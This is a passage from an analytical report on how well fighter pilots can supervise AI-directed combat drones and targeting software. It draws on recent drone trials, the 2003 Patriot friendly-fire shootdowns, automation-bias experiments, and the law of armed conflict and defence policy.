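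These flights divided the work sensibly between a person, who decided which enemy each aircraft should attack, and software, which worked out how to fly the attack. But with only two friendly jets and two enemies, they involved little battle management. Nothing in Wylie's account suggests that the enemy pilots could choose their own tactics, so the flights are best graded as live flight with scripted targets.

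An F-22 pilot later directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that General Atomics uses to develop autonomous flight, according to Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor*. The U.S. Air Force then moved on to the drones it plans to use in combat, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The first types are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury, whose prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

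Flying beside a drone is easier than directing it. Newdick (2026) reported in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* that a YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35s by September 2026, but that Anduril was still working towards a demonstration of true teaming. Nobody controlled the drones from the fighters during that summer's joint flights.

That changed in early October, when an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A drone. The pilot sent it what the Air Force called high-level directives instead of steering it. The drone's software turned the directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The flight matters because the F-22 will be the first fighter to direct these drones in service, as Trevithick (2026) noted in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*.

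In this limited test, one pilot directed one drone, which is much less work than managing several drones and seven other crewed fighters in the same battle. The public description also doesn't make clear how much the pilot left to the software. "Patrol this area" and "protect me from that fighter" are both high-level directives, but the second leaves the drone many more decisions.

In August 2026 the Air Force also tested a portable ground station for controlling the drones from dispersed bases. Pilots' success in controlling drones from the cockpit does not show that it is the best place to control them.

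### Live missiles and large orders

On 15 July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026). The operator was presumably on the ground, since no F-22 pilot controlled this type of drone until October. In November a YFQ-42A fired the same kind of missile at another digital target, this time from an internal weapons bay, according to Stassis's *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026). An internal bay makes the aircraft harder to see on radar.

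The shots tested whether the drones could carry and launch a missile safely and pass target data to it. They did not test choosing targets, the hardest part of an engagement, because a digital target cannot turn out to be an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Both types of drone were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). An exercise with other forces could provide better evidence if the drones and their controllers have to respond to surprises.

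Purchases have moved faster than the trials. In June 2026 the Air Force cleared both types for production (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It also chose six companies to supply mission autonomy software, which carries out a drone's combat tasks (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). The first contracts cover 150 aircraft, and the 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for procurement and $1.37 billion for research and development. In September the Air Force set a target of at least 500 drones by 2032, more than it had previously planned (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

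The Air Force ordered the aircraft almost four months before a fighter pilot first directed one of them. Ordering that early can make sense, because a drone can be useful as a missile carrier under close control, and new software can add abilities later. But the orders are not evidence that the Air Force has solved the problem of directing drones in battle.

Frequent software updates will also make trial results go out of date. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, said on a February 2026 panel that he wanted to be able to update the drones' mission software overnight or between flights (*AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Air & Space Forces Association, 2026). His teams run the software thousands of times in a virtual environment before flying it. The version that flies in October may behave differently from the one tested in September, which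 makes it harder to review a weapon before fielding it. Helfrich said that updates must not remove the human decision on lethal force, which he called a "red line".

### Flying well and managing well

Software has made more progress at flying than at managing a battle. In 2023 an AI system flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. These live flights against a human opponent are stronger evidence than anything DASH has produced, but they tested flying rather than battle management.

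Dogfights suit machine learning unusually well because the aircraft obey known physics, the result is clear within minutes, and a simulator can repeat the fight millions of times. Battle management has few of these advantages. A commander who sends fighters after a launcher instead of a bridge may not learn for days whether that was right, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise. The enemy also hides and uses decoys. Officers can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give a tanker or a risk to civilians, so there is no agreed score for the software to maximise.

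Skill in air combat does not imply skill in battle management, or the reverse, for software or for people. An excellent dogfighter may be a poor mission commander. A pilot can still send a drone to the wrong fight, even if it wins every fight it enters. A good weapon-matching tool could be valuable on a fighter whose drones fly clumsily. Buyers and commanders should therefore ask for separate evidence of each skill.

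Combat would be the best test, but there is little public evidence from it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of the Air Force's special operations command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" during Operation Epic Fury, an American combat operation (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). This shows that the service has used machine learning in war, but it is too little to count as evidence for AI in battle management, since a tool can save aircraft without identifying a target or directing a fighter. Automated identification has a longer combat record in missile defence, and that record includes the friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

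### When headquarters goes silent

The trials so far have mostly relied on working communications links. The Air Force Research Laboratory wants prototypes that can operate when those links fail. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AFRL broadens AI research to integrate electronic warfare*, the laboratory's 2026 plans include the Autonomous Aerial Mission Manager (A2M2), software that would reassign missions among a team of autonomous aircraft when they lose contact with higher headquarters or when the enemy shoots some of them down. The aircraft would exchange messages directly and decide on board, without a central computer.

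One common way to reassign jobs among drones is an auction. Suppose four drones share the jobs of watching a road, jamming a radar and carrying missiles, and the jamming drone is lost. Each survivor scores how well it could take over the jamming, allowing for its fuel, position and the job it would have to abandon. The drones exchange scores, and the one with the best score takes the job. A pilot might need a minute to work this out, while the software could do it in a second or two. The laboratory has not committed to this method, and its call for prototypes does not provide trial results.

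Replacing a lost jammer leaves the commander's plan intact, but replacing a lost missile carrier is more serious because a drone that was only meant to watch a launcher may now attack it. If a fighter pilot is still in contact with the drones, the software can propose the change and wait for the pilot's approval. If the pilot has also lost contact, the software would be making a choice that doctrine reserves for a person, unless someone approved that exact substitution before take-off.

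Jamming can also split a team of drones in two. Both halves may then attack the same launcher, because each has classified the other as destroyed and taken over its missions, or neither may attack, because each has classified the launcher as covered by the other. More capable software on each drone cannot fully solve this, because the two halves have different information. A commander could reduce the risk by giving each drone a fallback area before the mission, but that would sacrifice some of the flexibility that A2M2 is meant to provide.

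The laboratory is also still developing Air RAID, an assistant that would rank threats and recommend weapons for commanders handling thousands of friendly units, threats and targets at once. In a newer part of the programme, it is seeking software that plans electronic, cyber, information and physical attacks together. It will judge proposals on planning speed and on whether the resulting courses of action outperform those produced by planning each kind of attack separately. The second test comes closer than most of the published DASH figures to measuring whether the software improves a decision. To apply it fairly, the laboratory would need to run both sets of plans against an enemy who reacts to them.

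## Can a pilot supervise an AI's recommendations at combat speed?

A pilot supervises software only if they can catch and reject a bad recommendation. Verney and Vinçotte rest much of their case on the pilot's right of veto, but a veto can be a formality. To use one well, a pilot needs enough time to check the recommendation, an understanding of why the software made it, some information from outside the software, and a workable alternative.

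The software might mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher and recommend attacking it. With two seconds to object, the pilot can do little more than read the label. Even with a full minute, a pilot who sees only a picture the software has already interpreted has no independent way to check the recommendation. A pilot who doesn't know that the software recognises launchers mainly by their length would not think to ask whether fuel trucks are just as long. If a veto would leave the formation without a plan while a real launcher might be about to fire, the pilot will be reluctant to veto the attack. Verney and Vinçotte accept part of this, since they want simulator training that teaches crews how far to trust the AI and how to trace its reasoning.

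### How quickly the checking piles up

If r recommendations arrive per second and each takes t seconds to check, checking them all would take a fraction r × t of the pilot's time. When r × t exceeds 1, some recommendations go unchecked, however skilled the pilot is.

The figures in this example are invented. During a quiet part of the mission, the software makes two recommendations a minute and the pilot needs 12 seconds to check each, so checking takes 24 seconds of every minute, a load of 0.4. Then enemy fighters take off, a launcher appears, and the rate rises to six a minute. Checking them all would now take 72 seconds per minute, a load of 1.2, so even a pilot who did nothing else could check only five of every six.

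A pilot also has to fly the aircraft, talk on the radio and watch for threats. If these tasks take up 60 per cent of the pilot's attention, only 24 seconds a minute remain for checking recommendations. That is enough for two checks, so four of the six recommendations go unchecked. The real limit in a cockpit is therefore well below 1, and it falls further when the pilot has to dodge a missile.

Recommendations can also arrive in bunches, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose three arrive per minute on average, but six come at once when an enemy formation appears. At 12 seconds each, a pilot who dropped everything else would need 72 seconds to check them all. If each needs an answer within 30 seconds, the pilot can check only two. The other four lapse if the software needs the pilot's consent, but go ahead unchecked if it acts unless the pilot stops it.

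Designers can reduce the load in several ways, but each of them takes some judgment away from the pilot.

| Approach | What the pilot checks each minute | Load | Cost in judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 recommendations, 12 seconds each | 1.2 | Some go unchecked, and chance decides which |
| Filtering: the software shows only the two it ranks as most serious | 2 recommendations, 12 seconds each | 0.4 | The software decides what deserves a look |
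| Grouping: the software combines recommendations in threes | 2 groups, 20 seconds each | 0.67 | One bad recommendation can hide among two good ones |
| Approval in advance: a commander clears half of them before take-off | 3 recommendations, 12 seconds each | 0.6 | The commander decides without seeing the situation |
| Glancing: the pilot checks less carefully | 6 recommendations, 4 seconds each | 0.4 | The pilot reads the label and skips the evidence |

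A pilot with 40 per cent of their time available can only use filtering or glancing. Filtering can hide the software's mistakes, because anything it wrongly judges unimportant will also stay off the pilot's screen. The software might file a drone's change of course as routine when the change leaves a tanker unprotected. Glancing is worse, but a busy pilot will do it if nobody has planned a better method.

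Combining approaches works better. If a commander clears routine drone movements before take-off and the software groups the remaining three recommendations, the pilot has one group to check each minute. If each check takes 20 seconds, the load is 0.33, and the pilot still sees every recommendation that the commander did not clear. This combination requires someone to decide carefully before the mission which movements are routine.

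### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews of American Patriot missile batteries already supervised software at combat speed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their computers followed programmed criteria instead of learning from data, so the case offers little evidence about the accuracy of modern software, but a good deal about the people who have to supervise it.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was flying straight at the battery. The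 crew sent the usual coded challenge, received no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

The software had correctly applied criteria that were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, so the criteria covered a very wide range of flight paths, including that of a Tornado coming down to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

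According to the British board that investigated the shot, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by a US Army researcher who studied the accidents, gives less than ten seconds. The board's figure is probably more reliable, because it investigated this particular shot, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing. Even a short delay might have saved the aircraft, since the board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had no way of knowing that, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

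The crew also had almost no independent information. Its main check was the coded challenge, but the lack of a reply was already one of the reasons the software had classified the track as a missile, so it added no new evidence. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

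Others might have corrected the mistake, but the battery could not easily reach them because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It had to relay messages to battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

American investigators gave a narrower explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British board listed the transponder as only one of eight groups of contributing factors. The British account is more useful to cockpit designers, because transponders will occasionally fail and a supervisor should be able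 to cope when one does.

### Why a second opinion did not help

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time more people took part in the decision, including a command centre. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which gave the track the same label. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. The reports seemed to confirm one another, and everyone became "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

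A second opinion is valuable only if it can be wrong for different reasons than the first. Suppose a battery mislabels one friendly aircraft in 10,000. If two batteries make their mistakes independently, both will mislabel the same aircraft only once in 100 million encounters. If the same flight path fools both, the figure stays close to one in 10,000, but the crews will feel far more certain. A fighter pilot could easily become overconfident in the same way when two drones running the same software both report a launcher. An infrared image from one drone and a report from troops on the ground would be much better evidence.

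The two accidents look rare as a share of all flights but frequent as a share of Patriot engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, which works out to roughly one wrong shot per 20,000 sorties. But Patriot units engaged only nine real missiles, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

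Supervisors can easily confuse how often the software mislabels an object with how often its warnings are wrong. A Patriot crew could rightly believe that the software hardly ever mistook an aircraft for a missile, and still be wrong to treat a missile warning as almost certain. Real missiles were so rare that a tiny error rate among thousands of aircraft produced a substantial share of the warnings crews acted on. A pilot hunting launchers would face the same problem. Suppose there are five launchers among 10,000 trucks, and the software mislabels one truck in a thousand as a launcher. Even if it finds all five launchers, it will also report ten false ones, so two-thirds of its reports will be wrong.

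### What the crews had learned to do

Hawley traces the accidents back to decisions others made years before the war. As engineers added automation, the crews' job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but the Army did not work out which decisions it was leaving to them or whether they could reasonably make those decisions. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but neither software upgrades nor crew training fully dealt with the problem, and many users still believed Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

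The British board found that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills in keeping track of aircraft had withered after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, and that its own board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

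This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It would be unfair to blame the crews personally, because they had mostly done what the Army taught them to do. There was also a good reason for the automatic mode. The Defense Science Board observed that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. But Iraq fired only a few missiles, into a sky full of friendly aircraft, and the crews were still operating as if they faced a mass attack.

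The Army tried to correct the problem by writing new software and creating a larger command post to take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van. Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for and carry out a test of these changes in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required performance, and both mistaken shots at friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test shows that adding people and information is not enough if crews have not practised working with them, though better-trained crews might have done well with the new arrangement.

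### How often people follow bad advice

Experiments can measure automation bias more directly than accident inquiries, but so far they have used much simpler tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as tail shape to judge whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly obscured pictures, with either ten or seven seconds for each.

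In most rounds, participants then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that they would change their answers after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make pilots trust AI more without making them better at judging when to trust it.

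Results from the public may not predict how officers behave. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study.

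Those percentages make people look more careful than they were, because the totals include trials in which the AI's advice was right. How often people followed wrong advice is a better measure of how well a veto works. Allowing for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets did so 8.3 per cent of the time, or about once in twelve, and the public 18.2 per cent, even though the task was simple and the answer was visible.

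Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which could be fatal for a pilot who ignores a correct warning. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis appears to count trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, and a cadet who kept that answer was not rejecting the advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, which suggests that it did not exclude the matching trials.

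The cadets' better results could come from their military training, their greater knowledge of AI or their skill at the task. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, although in the statistical model practice scores did not significantly predict errors. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

The task would be much harder in a cockpit. The cadets judged one still picture at a time, and mistakes had no consequences for them. The experiment also could not test whether people miss a threat because the software has failed to flag it, an especially important error for a pilot who relies on filtered recommendations. More accurate software would not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation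 was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The experiments can be combined with the earlier workload example, in which the software makes 60 recommendations in ten busy minutes, to compare automation bias with overload. Suppose six recommendations are wrong and the software acts on each one unless the pilot objects. A pilot who checked all 60 as well as the cadets did would let through an average of 0.5 bad recommendations. A pilot with time to check only a third would let through about 4.2, including four that were never checked. Reducing automation bias is worthwhile, but in this example giving the pilot enough time to check every recommendation would stop far more of the bad ones.

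### Would people do better without the software?

People also misidentify targets on their own, so the Patriot accidents do not prove that automation made things worse. The Defense Science Board described a third incident from the same campaign, in which an American aircraft's crew fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy missile unit. In 1994, 26 people died after two Black Hawk helicopters were visually misidentified, according to the US Congress's investigative agency (GAO, 1997).

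People sometimes overrule a machine that is right. When the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule requiring human judgment would not have saved the airliner, because the crew's judgment was wrong.

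A more recent accident is harder to assign to either side. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025) describes how the cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, and narrowly missed a second. The crew of the downed jet survived. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, despite having the authority and, by then, good reason to do so. A fighter pilot who has to work out what a distant drone is doing could be just as slow.

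Determining whether supervised software is safer than people alone would take an experiment, because individual accidents cannot settle the question. The same pilots would fly the same simulated missions with and without the software, in random order, and in a third condition the software would decide by itself. Researchers would need to count missed threats as well as attacks on friendly forces and civilians, since a crew could avoid hitting the wrong target by never firing. The DASH experiments compared crews with and without software, but not in a cockpit.

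Such an experiment would need many encounters because errors are rare. If a crew wrongly fires at one friendly aircraft in 20,000, researchers would have to simulate about 40,000 encounters to see two mistakes. They could instead stage many of the hardest cases, such as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder descending towards a radar, and then adjust the results for how often such cases occur in war. The scenarios should also include ordinary traffic in realistic proportions, since a pilot who expects a trick in every encounter will check more carefully than one who has seen only correct recommendations for a month.

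The comparison should also record whether mistakes repeat. A tired pilot may misidentify a truck that the next pilot would recognise, but software that makes this mistake will repeat it in every aircraft running the same version until somebody corrects it. Two systems with the same average error rate could therefore pose very different risks on the first day of a war.

### Confidence displays, training and broader tasks

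Many designers would start by showing the pilot how confident the software is, and the experiments give this some support. West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, in 8.5 per cent of trials against 4.6 per cent otherwise. Comparable members of the public changed their answers about equally often either way. In the larger nine-country sample, the description of the adviser had a much greater effect on people who already trusted AI than on those who did not. A statement about reliability can therefore help, but mainly with users who can and will take it into account.

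However, the participants read a general description of the adviser's testing, and a cockpit display would more likely attach a number to each recommendation. That number can mislead if it is high for a bad reason. The Tornado met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a confidence score based on those criteria would have been high. Showing the pilot what evidence is missing would be more useful. A pilot who reads "probable launcher, radar only, no image" knows what to check, while one who reads "launcher, 90 per cent" is more likely to just agree. Kahn and colleagues cite supporting research, which found that designs that prompt people to verify a recommendation reduce automation bias the most, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

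The cadets' training results are encouraging but do not establish cause, and the later Patriot test is a warning that completing a course proves little. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise on confusing scenarios that included surprises. For pilots, this would mean simulator missions in which the software is usually right but occasionally wrong in plausible ways. Instructors should measure both how many errors each pilot catches and how many good recommendations the pilot rejects, because pilots scored only on the errors they caught could pass by vetoing everything that looked unusual.

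Some of the best remedies don't depend on the supervisor's alertness. The British board concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted transponder would have prevented the shot. The commander who reviewed its findings recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a control post after take-off, and that the cockpit display a warning for every kind of transponder failure. Both measures deal with the fault minutes or hours before a missile crew has to decide whether to fire. A fighter pilot could similarly check before the mission that the drones have current lists of friendly units and protected sites.

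The pilot's workload would also fall if the pilot gave drones whole tasks instead of approving each step. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three drones each propose four course changes a minute and the pilot needs five seconds to check each one. Checking them would take the entire minute. If the pilot instead tells each drone to watch a stretch of road, and spends ten seconds giving each one a new task every two minutes, the work takes 15 seconds a minute. The test flights from an F-22 and an L-39 show that people can assign tasks this way from the air, but they are much weaker evidence that a person would notice a drone carrying out a task badly.

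The wording of the task still matters, because "watch this road" leaves any decision to attack with the pilot, while "stop any launcher on this road" does not. Even with the safer wording, the pilot has limited time to check proposed attacks. If the pilot has 24 seconds a minute for supervision and spends 15 of them assigning tasks to three drones, nine remain. A careful check takes 12 seconds, so the pilot can check three proposed attacks every four minutes. A commander who expects launchers to appear more often than that should give the pilot fewer drones or have someone outside the cockpit share the checking.

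## What do law and policy require of human judgment?

The law of armed conflict requires people to check certain things before they attack, but it does not set how long a pilot must spend considering a proposed attack. The main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that Britain, France and Germany have joined. The United States has not joined it but accepts the basic rules described here as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed.

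Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or their property. A missile launcher is a military objective. A fuel truck may be one too if it supplies an army, but a truck on its way to a village petrol station normally isn't. To apply this rule, software must therefore do more than tell trucks from launchers, because the same truck can be a lawful or unlawful target depending on who is using it.

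Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A programmer could try to build this into the weapon-matching formula by subtracting a penalty for each predicted civilian death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launcher is worth 10 points, a missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, and two people are likely to die in the building next door. With a penalty of 3 points per death, the attack scores plus 2 (8 − 6) and the software recommends it. With a penalty of 5, it scores minus 2 (8 − 10).

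The law does not set the size of the penalty, and not every attack with a positive score is lawful. Whoever sets the penalty makes much of the proportionality judgment in advance, perhaps for every launcher in the war. The launcher's 10 points should also vary, because it matters far more if it is about to fire at a city than if it has run out of missiles.

Precautions are the steps attackers take to follow the other two rules, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller warhead or waiting for a bus to pass. Attackers must do everything "feasible" to verify a target. When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations.

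What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances, and this matters a great deal for delegation. If a launcher is about to fire, an eight-minute check at headquarters may not be feasible. If the launcher is driving away and the radio works, the check is probably feasible, and a commander who skips it by handing the decision to a pilot will need a better reason than speed.

The rules are somewhat less strict for the air combat in which NATO learned to delegate. Most of the protocol's rules on attacks cover targets on land and fighting that may harm civilians on land. For other combat in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, considers that slightly less demanding than "all feasible precautions". A pilot whose authority to attack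 is extended from bombers over the sea to launchers beside a road therefore has stricter legal duties and targets that are harder to identify.

### Who plans or decides upon the attack?

Article 57 places most precautionary duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It is not obvious who that is when headquarters sets the limits, software proposes a target and a pilot does not reject it.

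Software cannot hold obligations under the law of armed conflict. A group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which met under a United Nations weapons convention until 2026, provisionally agreed on this point. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

The commander plans the attack in the ordinary sense, even without knowing which launcher the pilot will find. A commander who allows attacks on one type of launcher, in one area, for two hours, has already decided much about who might be killed. Switzerland once declared that the duties in this part of Article 57 fell only on officers at battalion level or above, but later withdrew the declaration. Rank is no longer a good reason to exclude pilots from these duties, and a pilot who picks a target in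 flight clearly decides upon an attack.

A pilot's silence is harder to classify. When a pilot could stop an attack, understands what will happen and has time to think, letting it go ahead is a decision like any other. Britain's statement on ratification limits the duty to cancel or suspend an attack to people who have both the authority and the "practical possibility" to do so. A pilot with a veto button and two seconds to use it while dodging a missile has the authority but almost no practical possibility. The real decision then belongs to the commander who approved an arrangement in which nobody would have time to review the attack, and the commander cannot treat the pilot's veto as the required check.

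According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the experts' talks argued that once personnel have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". This argument is sound for identifying the target but weaker for judging proportionality. If planners choose a launcher at 14:00 and a drone fires at 14:40, a school bus may have stopped beside the launcher in the meantime. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, so somebody has to keep watching the target, or at least keep the time between the decision and the strike short.

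When a decision is shared, each participant may also assume that another has done the checking. The table illustrates one way to divide the work for an attack on a launcher, but the law does not prescribe this division.

| Duty | Commander, before take-off | Software, in flight | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Decides which sensors must agree | Compares their data | Looks at the image and asks for another if in doubt |
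| Choose a weapon that limits harm | Rules out large warheads near villages | Ranks the remaining weapons | Picks one, or waits |
| Avoid excessive harm | Sets a ceiling on expected deaths | Estimates deaths from maps and the time of day | Judges whether this launcher is worth it now |
| Cancel if the facts change | Sets a time when the authority ends | Flags movement near the target | Calls off the attack |

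The pilot's column lists four tasks. If the workload leaves the pilot time for only one, the commander has to assign the other three to someone outside the cockpit or forbid the attack.

### Does advisory software need a legal review?

Article 36 of the protocol obliges a state to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States, which is outside the protocol, conducts reviews under its own policy. Türkiye, also outside the protocol, told the experts' group in September 2026 that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

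An armed drone plainly needs a legal review, but a program that ranks launchers on a pilot's screen may not if the requirement is read narrowly, because the program harms nobody until a person acts on it. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews supports a broader reading, because it covers weapons in the widest sense and the ways in which forces use them. Under that reading, a program that influences which vehicles a squadron attacks could qualify as a method of warfare.

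States have so far agreed on less than that. The experts' 2025 text described a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This description includes targeting software inside a drone as part of the weapon, but excludes advisory software that waits for the pilot's consent, because the pilot intervenes. Such advisory software is the kind most likely to reach a cockpit first, and the CSIS paper on autonomy proposed treating it as a weapon system in its own right.

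The broader reading is more sensible. If a ranking program misidentifies fuel trucks as launchers and busy pilots accept its advice, the trucks are destroyed just as they would be if the drone had chosen them. A review could also limit the program's use, for example by allowing it against aircraft over the sea but not against vehicles near a town.

Software updates complicate any review. In the same 2025 text, the experts wanted states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. That would include a retrained launcher detector but not a clearer map display. The U.S. Air Force wants to be able to update its drones' mission software overnight. Lawyers are unlikely to finish a careful review that quickly, so they would have to decide beforehand which kinds of change can go ahead on test results alone.

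### What the Pentagon, NATO, Britain and France ask for

American policy is the most detailed. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, "appropriate" is a flexible term, and the judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without requiring manual control.

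Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before developers start formal work on it and again before forces receive it. The edition of January 2023 exempts several kinds of weapon, and the exemptions matter for a fighter with drones:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, the category with a human in the loop. Software may find, identify and rank the candidates, provided that the operator selects the target.
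- **Supervised defensive weapons**, which protect crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or protect deployed drones. They may select only equipment as targets, not people.
- **Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment**, which would probably include a drone that jams a radar.

A drone told to attack any launcher it finds on a road fits none of these exemptions and would need senior approval. A program that proposes launchers as targets and waits for the pilot to press a button is exempt from senior approval, however little time the pilot has to decide, but legal review and the standard of human judgment still apply. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so it would not govern a cyber attack that the pilot requested.

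These details may be out of date, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 required an update of the directive by 3 September. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) may also be out of date. It dates from 8 April 2025, and the Air Force had not replaced it by June 2026, so it cannot reflect any changes that the memorandum brings.

NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and kept in its revised 2024 AI strategy, are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's 2026 air doctrine repeats the principle on responsibility, which calls for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. France, Croatia and Sweden recorded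 reservations to the doctrine when NATO issued it, but none concerned this passage. Allies can easily agree on this wording because it lets each of them decide how much judgment is appropriate.

Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence followed it with a directive on dependable AI, which sets out how defence staff should put the policy's ethical principles into practice. One principle is that the people concerned should understand the AI systems they work with. This principle is more useful to a cockpit designer than the requirement for "context-appropriate" involvement, because an instructor can test what a pilot understands.

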